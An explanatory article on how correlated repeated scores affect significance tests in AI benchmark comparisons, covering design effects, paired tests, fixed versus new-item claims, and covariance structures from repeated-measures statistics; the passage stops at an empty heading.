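# Choosing a covariance structure for significance tests on repeated AI benchmark runs

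## Repeated benchmark scores, correlation and false positives

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to score AI models, mostly to find out which of two models is better. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore often collect several scores per task by repeating attempts or by varying the prompt or grader. They may then run a significance test, which calculates whether chance alone could easily have produced the gap between two models' scores.

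Standard significance tests assume that scores are independent, but repeated scores are correlated because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. A test's covariance structure is the part of its statistical model that specifies which scores are correlated and how strongly. Choosing the wrong structure can raise the false positive rate from a nominal 5% to 30% or 50%, or make the test miss most real differences. Survey statisticians, economists and neuroscientists encountered this problem long before anyone tested language models, and most of the arithmetic comes from their work.

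### Two models, four items, three runs

The table shows invented scores for two models, A and B, which each answered four questions three times. Correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0.

| Item | A, runs 1 to 3 | A's mean | B, runs 1 to 3 | B's mean | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
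| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All | | 0.67 | | 0.42 | 0.25 |

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a run is one scored attempt by a model at an item. Model A got item 2 right, then wrong, then right again. The model had not changed in between; only the decoding seed had, that is, the randomness in generating an answer from a fixed model. (Training has random ingredients too, and a different training seed yields a different model. Here each model comes from a single training.)

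Model A leads by 25 points. The null hypothesis, the statement that a test may reject, is that the two models have the same expected score. Luck will sometimes produce a large gap even when the null hypothesis is true. The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis. Most analysts aim for 5%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that this figure has no deeper meaning, but they consider keeping to the chosen rate necessary for a useful test.

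The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, the square root of the gap's variance, and rejects when the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the mean of n independent scores, the standard error is √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of a single score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from this formula but warns against applying it to the pooled answers when a model has answered each question several times. Twelve scores from four items are not twelve independent draws. Miller treats the items as a sample from a larger, unseen population, and the calculations from the table make the same assumption. A claim about these four items alone would need a different variance.

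Covariance puts a number on the dependence. It is the average product of two scores' deviations from their own means, positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. To find it for two runs of one item, split each score into the model's overall mean, a shift that belongs to the item, and leftover noise that belongs to the run. The two runs have the item's shift in common and nothing else, so their covariance is the variance of those shifts, σ_b². With σ_w² for the variance of the noise, their correlation is

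ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The letters stand for intraclass correlation. The same number is the share of the score variance that lies between items.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates both parts from 0/1 scores. The estimate of σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p) × m/(m − 1) over all items, where p is the fraction of m runs in which the model passes an item. The estimate of σ_b² is the variance of the item means minus σ_w²/m. Model A has one mixed item, so its σ_w² is 0.083. Its item means have a variance of 0.222, so σ_b² is 0.222 − 0.028 = 0.194, and the ICC is 0.194/0.278 = 0.70.

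### The design effect

Take N items with m runs each. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. One item supplies m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ICC × σ²:

Var(item total) = mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Different items are independent, so N such totals simply add up. Dividing the sum by the number of scores, Nm, divides its variance by (Nm)²:

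Var(mean) = (σ² / Nm) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The first factor is the variance the mean would have if all scores were independent. The bracket is the design effect, the true variance of the mean divided by that first factor. The survey statistician Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965. Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor, and MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, derive it from the same pairwise terms. The derivation assumes that all runs of an item share one variance and one correlation, a pattern called compound symmetry.

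For model A the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.70 = 2.4. The independence formula gives a standard error of √(0.278/12) = 0.152, and the correct figure is √2.4 times larger, 0.236. Averaging each item's three runs and then working with the four item means gives 0.236 directly. The shortcut p(1 − p) underestimates the variance of one score when there are so few items, giving 0.222 here instead of 0.278. Dividing the twelve scores by 2.4 gives an effective sample size of five. Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Clustered Data*, note that the effective sample size always lies between the number of subjects and the number of observations, here four items and twelve scores.

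Group size matters as much as the ICC does. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, shows that with an ICC of only 0.01, the standard error must be multiplied by 1.04 for groups of 10, by 1.41 for groups of 100 and by 3.31 for groups of 1,000. This is because a group of m scores has m variances but m² − m covariances. MacKinnon and colleagues stress that in a large enough group the covariances dominate even when each of them is tiny. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore harmless across three runs of an item but serious across a thousand answers marked by one lenient grader.

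### From design effect to false-positive rate

Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and an analyst computes the standard error of the gap as if all scores were independent. Write D for the design effect of the gap, its true variance divided by the variance the analyst used. If the two models answered separate sets of items and each mean has the same design effect, the gap has that design effect too. The ratio of gap to standard error ought to have variance 1. It has variance D, and the chance that it lands beyond ±1.96 is the chance that a standard normal variable lands beyond ±1.96/√D:

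false-positive rate = 2 × Φ(−1.96 / √D)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Design effect of the gap | True standard error ÷ assumed one | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 17% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 8 | 2.83 | 49% |

A design effect of 4 is not unusual. Zhou and colleagues ran language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median ICC of 0.744, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4. Adding runs makes the naive test worse. At the same ICC, twenty runs per problem would raise the false-positive rate to about 61%, while the analyst would believe there was four times as much evidence as with five runs.

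*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) shows how much treating repeated measurements as independent can change the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Two rats come from a population with a mean of 50, and an experimenter measures each of them ten times. A test of whether the population mean is 50 gives p = 0.00000027 if it treats the 20 measurements as independent, and p = 0.287 if it uses one average per rat. Real data show a smaller effect in the same direction. Moen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on whether fatty acids enlarge the neurons of mice, in which each mouse supplied many neurons and the ICC was 0.2. Pooling all neurons gave a standard error of 1.90 and p = 0.099. Two models that accounted for the grouping of neurons within mice gave standard errors of 4.86 and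 5.04, with p above 0.6.

The formula can underestimate the false-positive rate. Lazic reports a result by the statisticians Scariano and Davenport for two conditions with ten observations each and an ICC of 0.30 within each condition. The false-positive rate is 37%, but the formula gives only 31%, based on a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.30 = 3.7. All ten observations in a condition share a single shift, which doesn't affect their spread around their own average, so the analyst also underestimates σ², by a factor of 1 − 0.30 = 0.7. The true variance of the difference in means is therefore 3.7/0.7 = 5.3 times the assumed one, which gives the 37% once the t-test's slightly stricter threshold for small samples is included. This second error is negligible with dozens or hundreds of items per model, but it matters when the comparison depends on very few groups.

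### Which way the error goes

Everything so far concerned correlation among one model's own scores. Two models that answer the same items are also correlated with each other, since both tend to pass the easy items and fail the hard ones. The variance of their gap is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B stand for the two mean scores. Positive correlation among A's own runs raises Var(A). An analyst who ignores it gets a standard error that is too small and too many false positives. Positive correlation between the models raises Cov(A, B), which enters with a minus sign. An analyst who ignores that gets a standard error that is too large and a test that is too cautious. If both means have the same variance and their correlation is r, the true variance of the gap is 1 − r times the variance under independence.

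Kübler and colleagues give typical numbers for the second error. They compare a model with a compressed copy of itself, scored once per item. Accuracy is near 50%, so a single score has a variance of 0.25. If the two versions' scores were independent, the accuracy gap over N items would have a variance of 0.5/N. But the versions disagree on only about 10% of items. The difference on one item is +1 or −1 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so under the null hypothesis its variance equals the disagreement rate, 0.10, and the gap's true variance is 0.10/N. Assuming independence therefore makes the variance five times too large and the standard error √5, or about 2.2, times too large. This corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.8 between the two versions' scores.

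The naive test, which treats the two accuracies as independent, has a false-positive rate of only 0.001%, but it misses many real differences. On 1,000 items it rejects only when the gap reaches 4.4 points, while a paired test on the item-by-item differences rejects at 2.0. If compression really lowers accuracy by 3 points, the naive test will detect the loss about 8% of the time and the paired test about 85%. In one comparison that Kübler and colleagues ran on 25,282 items, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points. The naive test gives a standard error of 0.44 points, so the ratio of the loss to its standard error is 1.8, short of the 1.96 needed to reject. The paired test gives a standard error of 0.19 points and a ratio of about 4.2, well above that threshold.

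A model and its compressed copy are unusually alike, but scores from other pairs of models are also correlated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs and finds a rule of thumb for many benchmarks: with one answer per item, the variance of the paired difference is close to the variance of one model's score. This is half the variance that independence implies, a design effect of 0.5. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy around 50% would need to differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired test.

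Both errors can sit in one analysis and partly cancel. In the table of two models and four items, treating all 24 scores as independent gives the 25-point gap a standard error of 0.220. Averaging the runs of each item, but still treating the models as independent, raises it to 0.344. Working with the four differences in the last column brings it down to 0.160. An analyst who repaired only the first fault would thus have moved further from the right answer. (Four items are far too few for a real test, whichever standard error one uses.)

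Whether the naive test rejects too often or too rarely therefore depends on the comparison as well as on the data. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) gives an example with 40 groups of 10 observations and a correlation of 0.771 within groups. For a comparison between groups, such as two models tested on separate items, the true variance is 7.94 times the naive one. For a comparison within groups, such as two models tested on the same items, it is 0.23 times the naive one. By the formula above, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 49% of the time in the first case and 0.004% of the time in the second.

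Testing both models on the same items does not guarantee a conservative test, however. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, simulated neuroscience experiments in which every animal was measured under both conditions, much as every item here is given to both models. When animals differed only in their general level, ignoring the grouping reduced power, by up to about 25% in small samples. When the treatment effect also varied between animals, around an average of zero, the false-positive rate rose to between 20% and 50%, and even the smallest variation they tried could raise it to about 20%. A model that gave each animal its own level but assumed the same effect for all did no better. The equivalent in a benchmark is one model reliably beating the other on some items and reliably losing on others. If an analyst subtracts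 B's score from A's on each run and treats every difference as independent, the test ignores the correlation among the m differences from one item, which all share that item's gap between the models. The design effect then applies with the ICC of the differences in place of the ICC of the scores. In the simulations, a paired t-test on one average per animal and condition kept the false-positive rate at its nominal level.

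## Deciding which items and runs a claim covers

In the table of four items, model A leads model B by 0.25. The paired standard error is 0.160, so the lead is 1.6 standard errors, too small to reject the null hypothesis. This standard error treats the four items as draws from a larger population. If the claim covers only these four items, their difficulties are constants, and only decoding can change the gap when someone repeats the experiment. Each model has a within-item variance σ_w² of 0.083, so the gap has a variance of (0.083 + 0.083)/12 = 0.0139 and a standard error of 0.118. The lead is then 2.1 standard errors, large enough to reject the null hypothesis.

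Both calculations are correct, but they test different null hypotheses. A fixed-benchmark claim is about a model's expected score on these exact items, while a new-item claim is about its expected score on the population the items came from. Statisticians call a factor random if the claim extends to levels the experiment did not include, and fixed if the claim covers only the levels tested.

The correlation between runs depends on what the claim covers. Two runs of the same item share a shift in score, which is a source of variance only if repeating the evaluation could bring different items. If the items are fixed, the shift is a constant and adds no covariance, so the runs vary independently around their item's mean. An analyst therefore needs to settle what the claim covers before estimating the correlation or choosing a covariance structure.

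The same decision arises for training, because a claim may concern either one trained model (the weights that a company will deploy) or the recipe that produced it. Suppose S models are trained with one recipe but different training seeds, and each is scored m times on the same N items. Let σ_t² be the variance among the models in expected score on those items.

| Claim | Random factors | Variance of the mean score |
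|---|---|---|
| This model on these items | Decoding seeds | σ_w²/(Nm) |
| This model on new items | Decoding seeds, items | σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(Nm) |
| This recipe on these items | Decoding seeds, training seeds | σ_t²/S + σ_w²/(NmS) |
| This recipe on new items | All three | σ_b²/N + σ_t²/S + σ_w²/(NmS) |

In the last row, σ_b² is the variance of the items' pass rates after averaging over training seeds. For a comparison of two models on the same items, σ_b² becomes the variance of the item-by-item differences in pass rate, and σ_w² becomes the sum of the two models' noise variances. Someone who trains only one model per recipe cannot estimate σ_t², however many items or decoding runs they use.

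Analysts also need to decide whether to treat prompts, judges and settings as fixed or random. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random because the conclusions should hold for others that could have been used. Messing treats models, including those that grade answers, as fixed because people choose them deliberately. The same goes for temperature, which controls how random the generated text is and which Messing likens to a dose. Treating too many factors as random can make intervals too wide. When Messing's nominal 95% intervals allowed for new judges even though the target was a fixed panel, they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

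### Too narrow for one claim, too wide for the other

Zhou and colleagues measured how far off an interval can be when an analyst doesn't decide which items and runs a claim covers. Their data has five runs on each of 99 programming problems, or 495 scores per model. For the median model, an interval that treats all 495 scores as independent is 2.05 times too narrow for a claim about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for a claim about these 99.

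The pooled calculation uses the spread of all scores around the overall mean, which contains both variance components, and divides it by the number of scores:

pooled variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²) / (Nm)

Pooling divides both σ_w² and σ_b² by Nm. This is right for the decoding noise σ_w² under either claim, because every score has fresh noise. For a claim about new items, the between-item variance σ_b² should be divided by N, because rerunning an item does not sample a new one, so pooling makes its contribution too small. For a claim about the fixed set, σ_b² should not be included at all, so pooling makes its contribution too large.

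GPT-4.1, for example, passed 59.6% of its runs, with a σ_b² of 0.188 and a σ_w² of 0.0545. The pooled 95% interval is 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 4.1 points for a claim about the fixed set of problems. For a claim about new problems, it is 17.6 points by the formula and 18.2 points by the procedure Zhou and colleagues used, which repeatedly resamples the problems and then the runs within each one.

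For new problems, the true variance is the pooled variance times the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. For the fixed set, the error runs the other way:

pooled variance / fixed-benchmark variance = 1 / (1 − ICC)

With five runs and the median ICC of 0.744, the square roots are 1.99 and 1.98, close to the measured factors. Both are near 2 by coincidence, because the two expressions are equal for five runs when the ICC is 0.75. For Qwen-Turbo, with an ICC of 0.95, the pooled interval was 2.2 times too narrow for one kind of claim and 4.5 times too wide for the other. More runs would worsen only the error that makes the interval too narrow.

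Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets with variances matched to those of another model, Qwen-Plus. The nominal 95% pooled interval contained the expected score on new problems in 66.6% of datasets and the expected score on the fixed set in all of them. The interval meant for the fixed set contained the expected score on that set in 93.6% of datasets and the expected score on new problems in 34.7%. For a claim about new problems, a test that rejects whenever the hypothesised score falls outside the interval would thus have a false-positive rate of 33% with the pooled interval and 65% with the fixed-set interval.

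### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance conditional on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. The summary in NIST's *New Report* notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, like models A and B above.

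A common standard error takes one result per question and divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The difference arises because the variance of single answers estimates σ_b² + σ_w². A new-item claim uses this sum when m is 1, but a fixed-benchmark claim uses only σ_w², which can't be estimated separately from one answer per item. Repeated runs are therefore necessary for a fixed-benchmark claim but optional for a new-item claim, where they add some precision.

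The task with the smaller standard error for benchmark accuracy can have the larger one for generalized accuracy. In NIST's data, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently across runs, but their accuracy varied more between penguin questions. With equal numbers of questions and runs, the penguin task would therefore give the smaller standard error for benchmark accuracy and the larger one for generalized accuracy.

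### A test on whole runs

One popular design avoids item-level correlations by reducing each pass over the benchmark to a single number. Ortin (2026) used this design in *SafeLLM4SE*, a method for evaluating language models in software engineering, to compare Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Each model ran at least 30 passes and continued until its 95% interval was no wider than one point. Gemini stopped at the minimum of 30, with an interval about 0.8 points wide, and Qwen needed 67. Ortin treated the 97 pass rates as independent observations and applied the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values from one group tend to rank above those from the other. Gemini averaged 93.35% and Qwen 82.38%. Every Gemini pass scored higher than every Qwen pass, and the interval for the difference ran from 10.3 to 11.6 points.

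The independence assumption holds for a claim about a fixed benchmark. The problems stay constant, so passes differ only through randomness in decoding, which is drawn separately for each pass. Ortin states that each model's interval describes repeated executions of the fixed set of 164 problems.

A claim about new items has to account for all 97 passes sharing the same 164 problems, and this analysis does not. The missing between-problem variance, σ_b², can be estimated from Ortin's figures. Gemini's pass rates had a standard deviation of 1.10 points, which implies a within-problem variance, σ_w², of 0.0110² × 164 = 0.020. A single 0/1 score at 93.35% accuracy has a variance of 0.062, so σ_b² is about 0.042. The standard error of Gemini's mean is 0.2 points for these problems and 1.6 points for new ones, eight times as much.

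An 11-point gap is significant under either calculation, but a smaller gap may not be. Two models could have these variances, a correlation of 0.5 between their pass probabilities across problems, and the same expected score on the wider population. One of them would still score a couple of points higher on the benchmark's 164 problems, because of chance in which problems were included. A comparison of mean pass rates over 30 and 67 passes would detect that difference about 75% of the time, and with enough passes it would nearly always detect it. This 75% is a false-positive rate if the test is of the new-item null hypothesis, but good power if it is of the fixed-benchmark null hypothesis, because the models really do differ on those 164 problems.

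### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the practice of testing people on a few words and drawing conclusions about language in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Edmund Coleman. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests many participants on them, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both may be right about their own lists, and new participants would confirm both results. But neither has evidence about nouns and verbs in general, because each mistook variation between words for a difference between the two categories.

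In Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, the same problem turns up in brain imaging. If m participants all see the same N stimuli, ignoring the variation between stimuli inflates the test statistic by a factor of roughly

√[(E + N × P + m × S) / (E + N × P + S)]

where E, P and S are here the variances due to error, participants and stimuli. Put runs in place of participants and set P to zero, and this is the square root of the design effect. The inflation disappears if every participant sees different stimuli, just as it would if every benchmark run used new items.

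How much damage this does depends on how much items vary. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) reports simulations in which tests that allowed for only one source of variation, participants or words, could exceed the intended false-positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when words varied little. The analogy with benchmarks is limited because nouns and verbs are different items, so differences in difficulty affect the comparison in full, as they would in a test of whether a model is better at chemistry than at physics. When two models answer the same questions, the difficulty they share cancels out, and only the variation in the gap between them remains.

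Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to GPT-4, which they asked to count how often a word appears in a list. They generated a new list for each of 500 trials per condition, so the usual margin of error covers only new lists of the same kind. On lists of 15 words, a trivial rewording of the question raised accuracy from 61.2% to 88.6%, although the margin of error for the first figure was about 4 points. On lists of 20 words, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. Ball and colleagues conclude that the conventional margin is only a lower bound on the uncertainty in a claim that GPT-4 can count words in a list.

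### When nobody sampled the items

Clark's critics replied that experimenters seldom draw their words at random. Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that researchers often match words across conditions or rotate them between conditions, which greatly reduces the bias Clark described (summarised in Schuurman's 2011 seminar slides). Benchmark authors do not sample at random either. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free problems from the website LeetCode and later dropped one. They concede that this is closer to a census of one release window than to a random draw, and that treating the problems as a sample from a population is an idealisation, so they report both intervals.

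The objection is correct about the sampling, but hardly anyone wants to know how well a model solves 99 particular problems that already have solutions. Westfall and colleagues checked 100 brain-imaging experiments and found that 63 used several stimuli and were clearly meant to generalise beyond them. *The generalizability crisis* extends the complaint to tasks and research sites, which psychologists also generalise over without treating them as random. NIST observes that AI evaluators, too, often regard benchmark questions as representative of a larger set.

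If the items are not a random sample, the new-item standard error still measures how much the average would move with another set of equally varied items. It leaves out any bias in how the items were chosen, so the real uncertainty about new items is probably larger. Switching to the fixed-benchmark standard error would narrow the interval even though the claim still covered new items. An analyst who finds the idea of a population of items unconvincing can limit the claim to the items tested. Sometimes that is the claim that matters, such as when a company checks whether a compressed model still passes its own acceptance tests.

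## What a wrong covariance model does in repeated-measures studies

The design effect 1 + (m − 1) × ICC assumes that every pair of scores from one item is equally correlated. This assumption often fails when people are measured several times. A patient's blood pressure today usually resembles last week's reading more than last year's. Statisticians call such data repeated measures, and since the 1950s they have worked out how much damage a wrong assumption about the correlations can do. In their studies, a person corresponds to an item and the person's m measurements to its runs.

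### Five covariance structures

Each matrix below shows a covariance structure for three measurements of one person. The diagonal holds the variance of each measurement, and the other entries hold the covariance of each pair.

Independence gives every measurement the same variance and no correlation with the others:

```
σ²    0     0
0     σ²    0
0     0     σ²
```

Compound symmetry, the pattern behind the design effect, adds one correlation for every pair, the ICC, written here as ρ. A model with a random intercept, which is a random effect for each person's general level, implies this structure:

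```
σ²    ρσ²   ρσ²
ρσ²   σ²    ρσ²
ρσ²   ρσ²   σ²
```

In the first-order autoregressive structure, AR(1), the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every step in time:

```
σ²    ρσ²   ρ²σ²
ρσ²   σ²    ρσ²
ρ²σ²  ρσ²   σ²
```

A random intercept and slope give each person a level and a straight-line trend. Let τ₀² be the variance of the levels, τ₁² the variance of the trends and σ² the variance of the noise. If levels and trends are uncorrelated and the measurements take place at times 0, 1 and 2, the matrix is

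```
τ₀² + σ²    τ₀²               τ₀²
τ₀²         τ₀² + τ₁² + σ²    τ₀² + 2τ₁²
τ₀²         τ₀² + 2τ₁²        τ₀² + 4τ₁² + σ²
```

The variances grow with time because people drift apart. An unstructured matrix assumes no pattern and leaves the data to determine every entry:

```
σ₁²   σ₁₂   σ₁₃
σ₁₂   σ₂²   σ₂₃
σ₁₃   σ₂₃   σ₃²
```

Compound symmetry and AR(1) have two parameters, however many measurements there are. A random intercept and slope model has four, including the covariance between intercept and slope. An unstructured matrix for m measurements has m(m + 1)/2, which is 6 for three measurements and 78 for twelve. Compromises include heterogeneous compound symmetry, which keeps the single correlation but lets the variances differ.

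### The error depends on the question

Suppose the true structure is AR(1) with a variance of 1 and ρ = 0.5, and each person has five equally spaced measurements, but the analyst assumes compound symmetry. With many people and no missing data, the estimated variance approaches 1 and the estimated correlation approaches 0.306, the average of the ten true pairwise correlations. Those correlations range from 0.5 between neighbouring measurements to 0.06 between the first and the last.

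How much this matters depends on what the analyst tests. In the table, the analyst computes one quantity per person and tests whether it differs between two groups of people. The formula used for the design effect also gives the false-positive rate from the ratio of the two variances.

| Quantity | True variance | Variance under compound symmetry | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
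| Average of all five measurements | 0.445 | 0.445 | 5% |
| Second measurement minus first | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2% |
| Last measurement minus first | 1.88 | 1.39 | 9% |
| Slope of the line through all five | 0.120 | 0.069 | 14% |

The variance of the average is correct because it depends only on the sum of the matrix entries, which compound symmetry preserves. The other three quantities are contrasts, weighted sums whose weights add up to zero. As in a paired comparison of two models, noise that the measurements share cancels out of a contrast. The slope depends mostly on the early and late measurements, which share little noise under AR(1). Compound symmetry gives them the same correlation as neighbouring measurements, so the analyst expects more noise to cancel than does.

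*Avoiding Bias in Mixed Model Inference for Fixed Effects* (Gurka, Edwards and Muller, 2011) showed that wrongly assuming compound symmetry for measurements over time can inflate the false-positive rate in this way. Taking more measurements per person raises the rate further, as adding runs does when an analyst ignores correlation altogether. In the AR(1) example, the false-positive rate for the slope rises from 14% with five measurements to 20% with ten.

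Recruiting more people doesn't correct the understated variance. With n people in each group, the true variance of the difference in mean slopes is 2 × 0.120/n, while the analyst uses 2 × 0.069/n. The ratio is 1.73 for any n. With a larger sample, the analyst only estimates the wrong structure more precisely, and Gurka and colleagues prove that the inflation persists in large samples.

The error can be much larger if people differ in their trends and the model has only a random intercept. Compound symmetry in effect gives every contrast the average variance of the m − 1 independent contrasts among m measurements. If nearly all the variation within people lies in their slopes, the true variance of the slope approaches its maximum, m − 1 times the assumed variance. The false-positive rate then approaches 33% with five measurements and 51% with ten. Aarts and colleagues' animal experiments had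 a version of this problem, because the treatment effect varied between animals but the model allowed only the animals' general levels to vary.

### Why small-sample corrections don't repair it

Analysts usually fit these structures with a mixed model, which combines fixed effects, such as the difference between treatments, with random effects or correlated errors. In small samples, the estimated variances and correlations are uncertain. The Kenward-Roger adjustment accounts for this by enlarging the standard errors and adjusting the degrees of freedom, which determine how strict a t-test or F-test is. But it assumes the chosen structure is correct, and the error from a wrong structure remains in large samples, where the adjustment becomes negligible.

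*Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much error remains, using simulated crossover trials in which each patient receives two treatments in one of two orders. The first treatment may still have an effect in the second period, and the paper tests whether this carryover differs between two subgroups of patients. Each patient is measured three times, at baseline and after each treatment. In the main scenario where the model's covariance structure was wrong, the measurements had variances of 9, 22 and 28. The correlation was 0.70 between neighbouring measurements and 0.30 between the first and the last.

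With 10 to 200 patients and 10,000 simulated trials per setting, the false-positive rate was 11.3% to 12.7% under compound symmetry and 4.4% to 6.5% with an unstructured matrix, both with the Kenward-Roger adjustment. An ordinary regression that ignored the correlations had a rate of 6.6% to 8.6%, so modelling them badly was worse here than ignoring them. Two errors in the regression probably offset each other. When Ren and colleagues generated data with equal variances and correlations, the same regression was too cautious, with a rate of 3.0% to 3.8%.

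The estimated effects were nearly unbiased under every structure, so an analyst could not tell from them that the model was wrong. The wrong model can also appear more powerful. With 60 patients and a true subgroup difference of 3 points, compound symmetry gave a significant result in 53% to 59% of trials, compared with 37% to 44% for the unstructured matrix. The extra detections came from standard errors that were too small, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only 87% to 89% of the time.

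### Sphericity and Box's epsilon

A slope is one contrast, but many studies test whether any of the means differ across K conditions or time points. The traditional method is repeated-measures analysis of variance. Its F-test divides the variation between condition means by the variation that remains after removing each person's general level.

This test assumes sphericity, which is slightly weaker than compound symmetry. Sphericity means that the difference between two conditions has the same variance for every pair of conditions. Compound symmetry guarantees this, because every difference then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). AR(1) data violate sphericity. In the example above, the variance is 1.00 for the difference between neighbouring measurements and 1.88 for the difference between the first and the last.

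In 1954 the statistician George Box introduced a number, ε (epsilon), for the size of the violation. Rescale the contrasts so that their squared weights add up to 1, and choose K − 1 of them that are uncorrelated with each other and have perpendicular weights. If their variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

ε = (sum of the λ)² / [(K − 1) × sum of the λ²]

If all the contrasts have the same variance, ε is 1. If one contrast has all the variance, ε is 1/(K − 1), its lowest possible value. Three AR(1) measurements with ρ = 0.5 have two contrasts, the trend with variance 0.75 and the curvature with variance 0.417, so the formula gives ε = 1.361/1.472 = 0.92. For five measurements with the same ρ, ε is 0.81.

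Box showed that multiplying both of the F-test's degrees of freedom by ε makes the test approximately valid again. With five conditions and 20 people, the degrees of freedom are normally 4 and 76. An ε of 0.81 reduces them to 3.2 and 61, which raises the threshold for significance from 2.49 to about 2.7.

The Greenhouse-Geisser correction estimates ε by inserting the sample covariances into Box's formula. This estimate tends to be too low when the true ε is near 1, which makes the test conservative. The Huynh-Feldt estimate is never lower than the Greenhouse-Geisser estimate and is less biased when the true ε exceeds 0.75.

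*Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated* (Blanca, Arnau and colleagues, 2023) compared the uncorrected and corrected tests in 437 settings, with 3, 4 or 6 measurements and 10 to 300 people. The researchers counted a test as robust if its false-positive rate lay between 2.5% and 7.5%, a common criterion from the psychologist James Bradley. The uncorrected F-test's rate exceeded 7.5% whenever ε was below 0.70, even with 300 people. Both corrected tests stayed within the limits in every setting. If the two corrections lead to different conclusions, Blanca and colleagues recommend Greenhouse-Geisser for estimates of ε below 0.60 and Huynh-Feldt otherwise. They also question the common practice of checking sphericity first with Mauchly's test, which misses small departures and has the wrong false-positive rate when the data aren't normal.

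With ε between 0.70 and 0.90, the uncorrected F-test had a false-positive rate of only about 6% to 7%. A test of one contrast in a model that assumes compound symmetry can have a much higher rate at similar values of ε. The F-test pools all the contrasts, so those with too much variance partly offset those with too little, but a test of one contrast has no such offset. The five AR(1) measurements have an ε of 0.81, yet the test of their slope has a false-positive rate of 14%. The matrix that Ren and colleagues used has an ε of 0.77 by Box's formula, and their test had a rate of about 12%. Multiplying the degrees of freedom by ε would not fix such a test, because the standard error itself is wrong.

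Haverkamp and Beauducel (2017), in *Violation of the Sphericity Assumption and Its Effect on Type-I Error Rates*, compared the F-test with mixed models. They simulated 20 to 100 people with 3, 6 or 9 measurements each and drew 5,000 samples per setting. To violate sphericity, they made the odd-numbered measurements correlate with each other at 0.80 and the even-numbered ones at either 0 or 0.50. A mixed model with compound symmetry and the uncorrected F-test gave almost identical false-positive rates in every setting. These rates were slightly inflated with three measurements and exceeded 7.5% with nine. Larger samples did not remove the inflation. The more severe violation, with correlations of 0 and 0.80, produced more false positives than the one with 0.50 and 0.80.

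### The cost of an unstructured matrix

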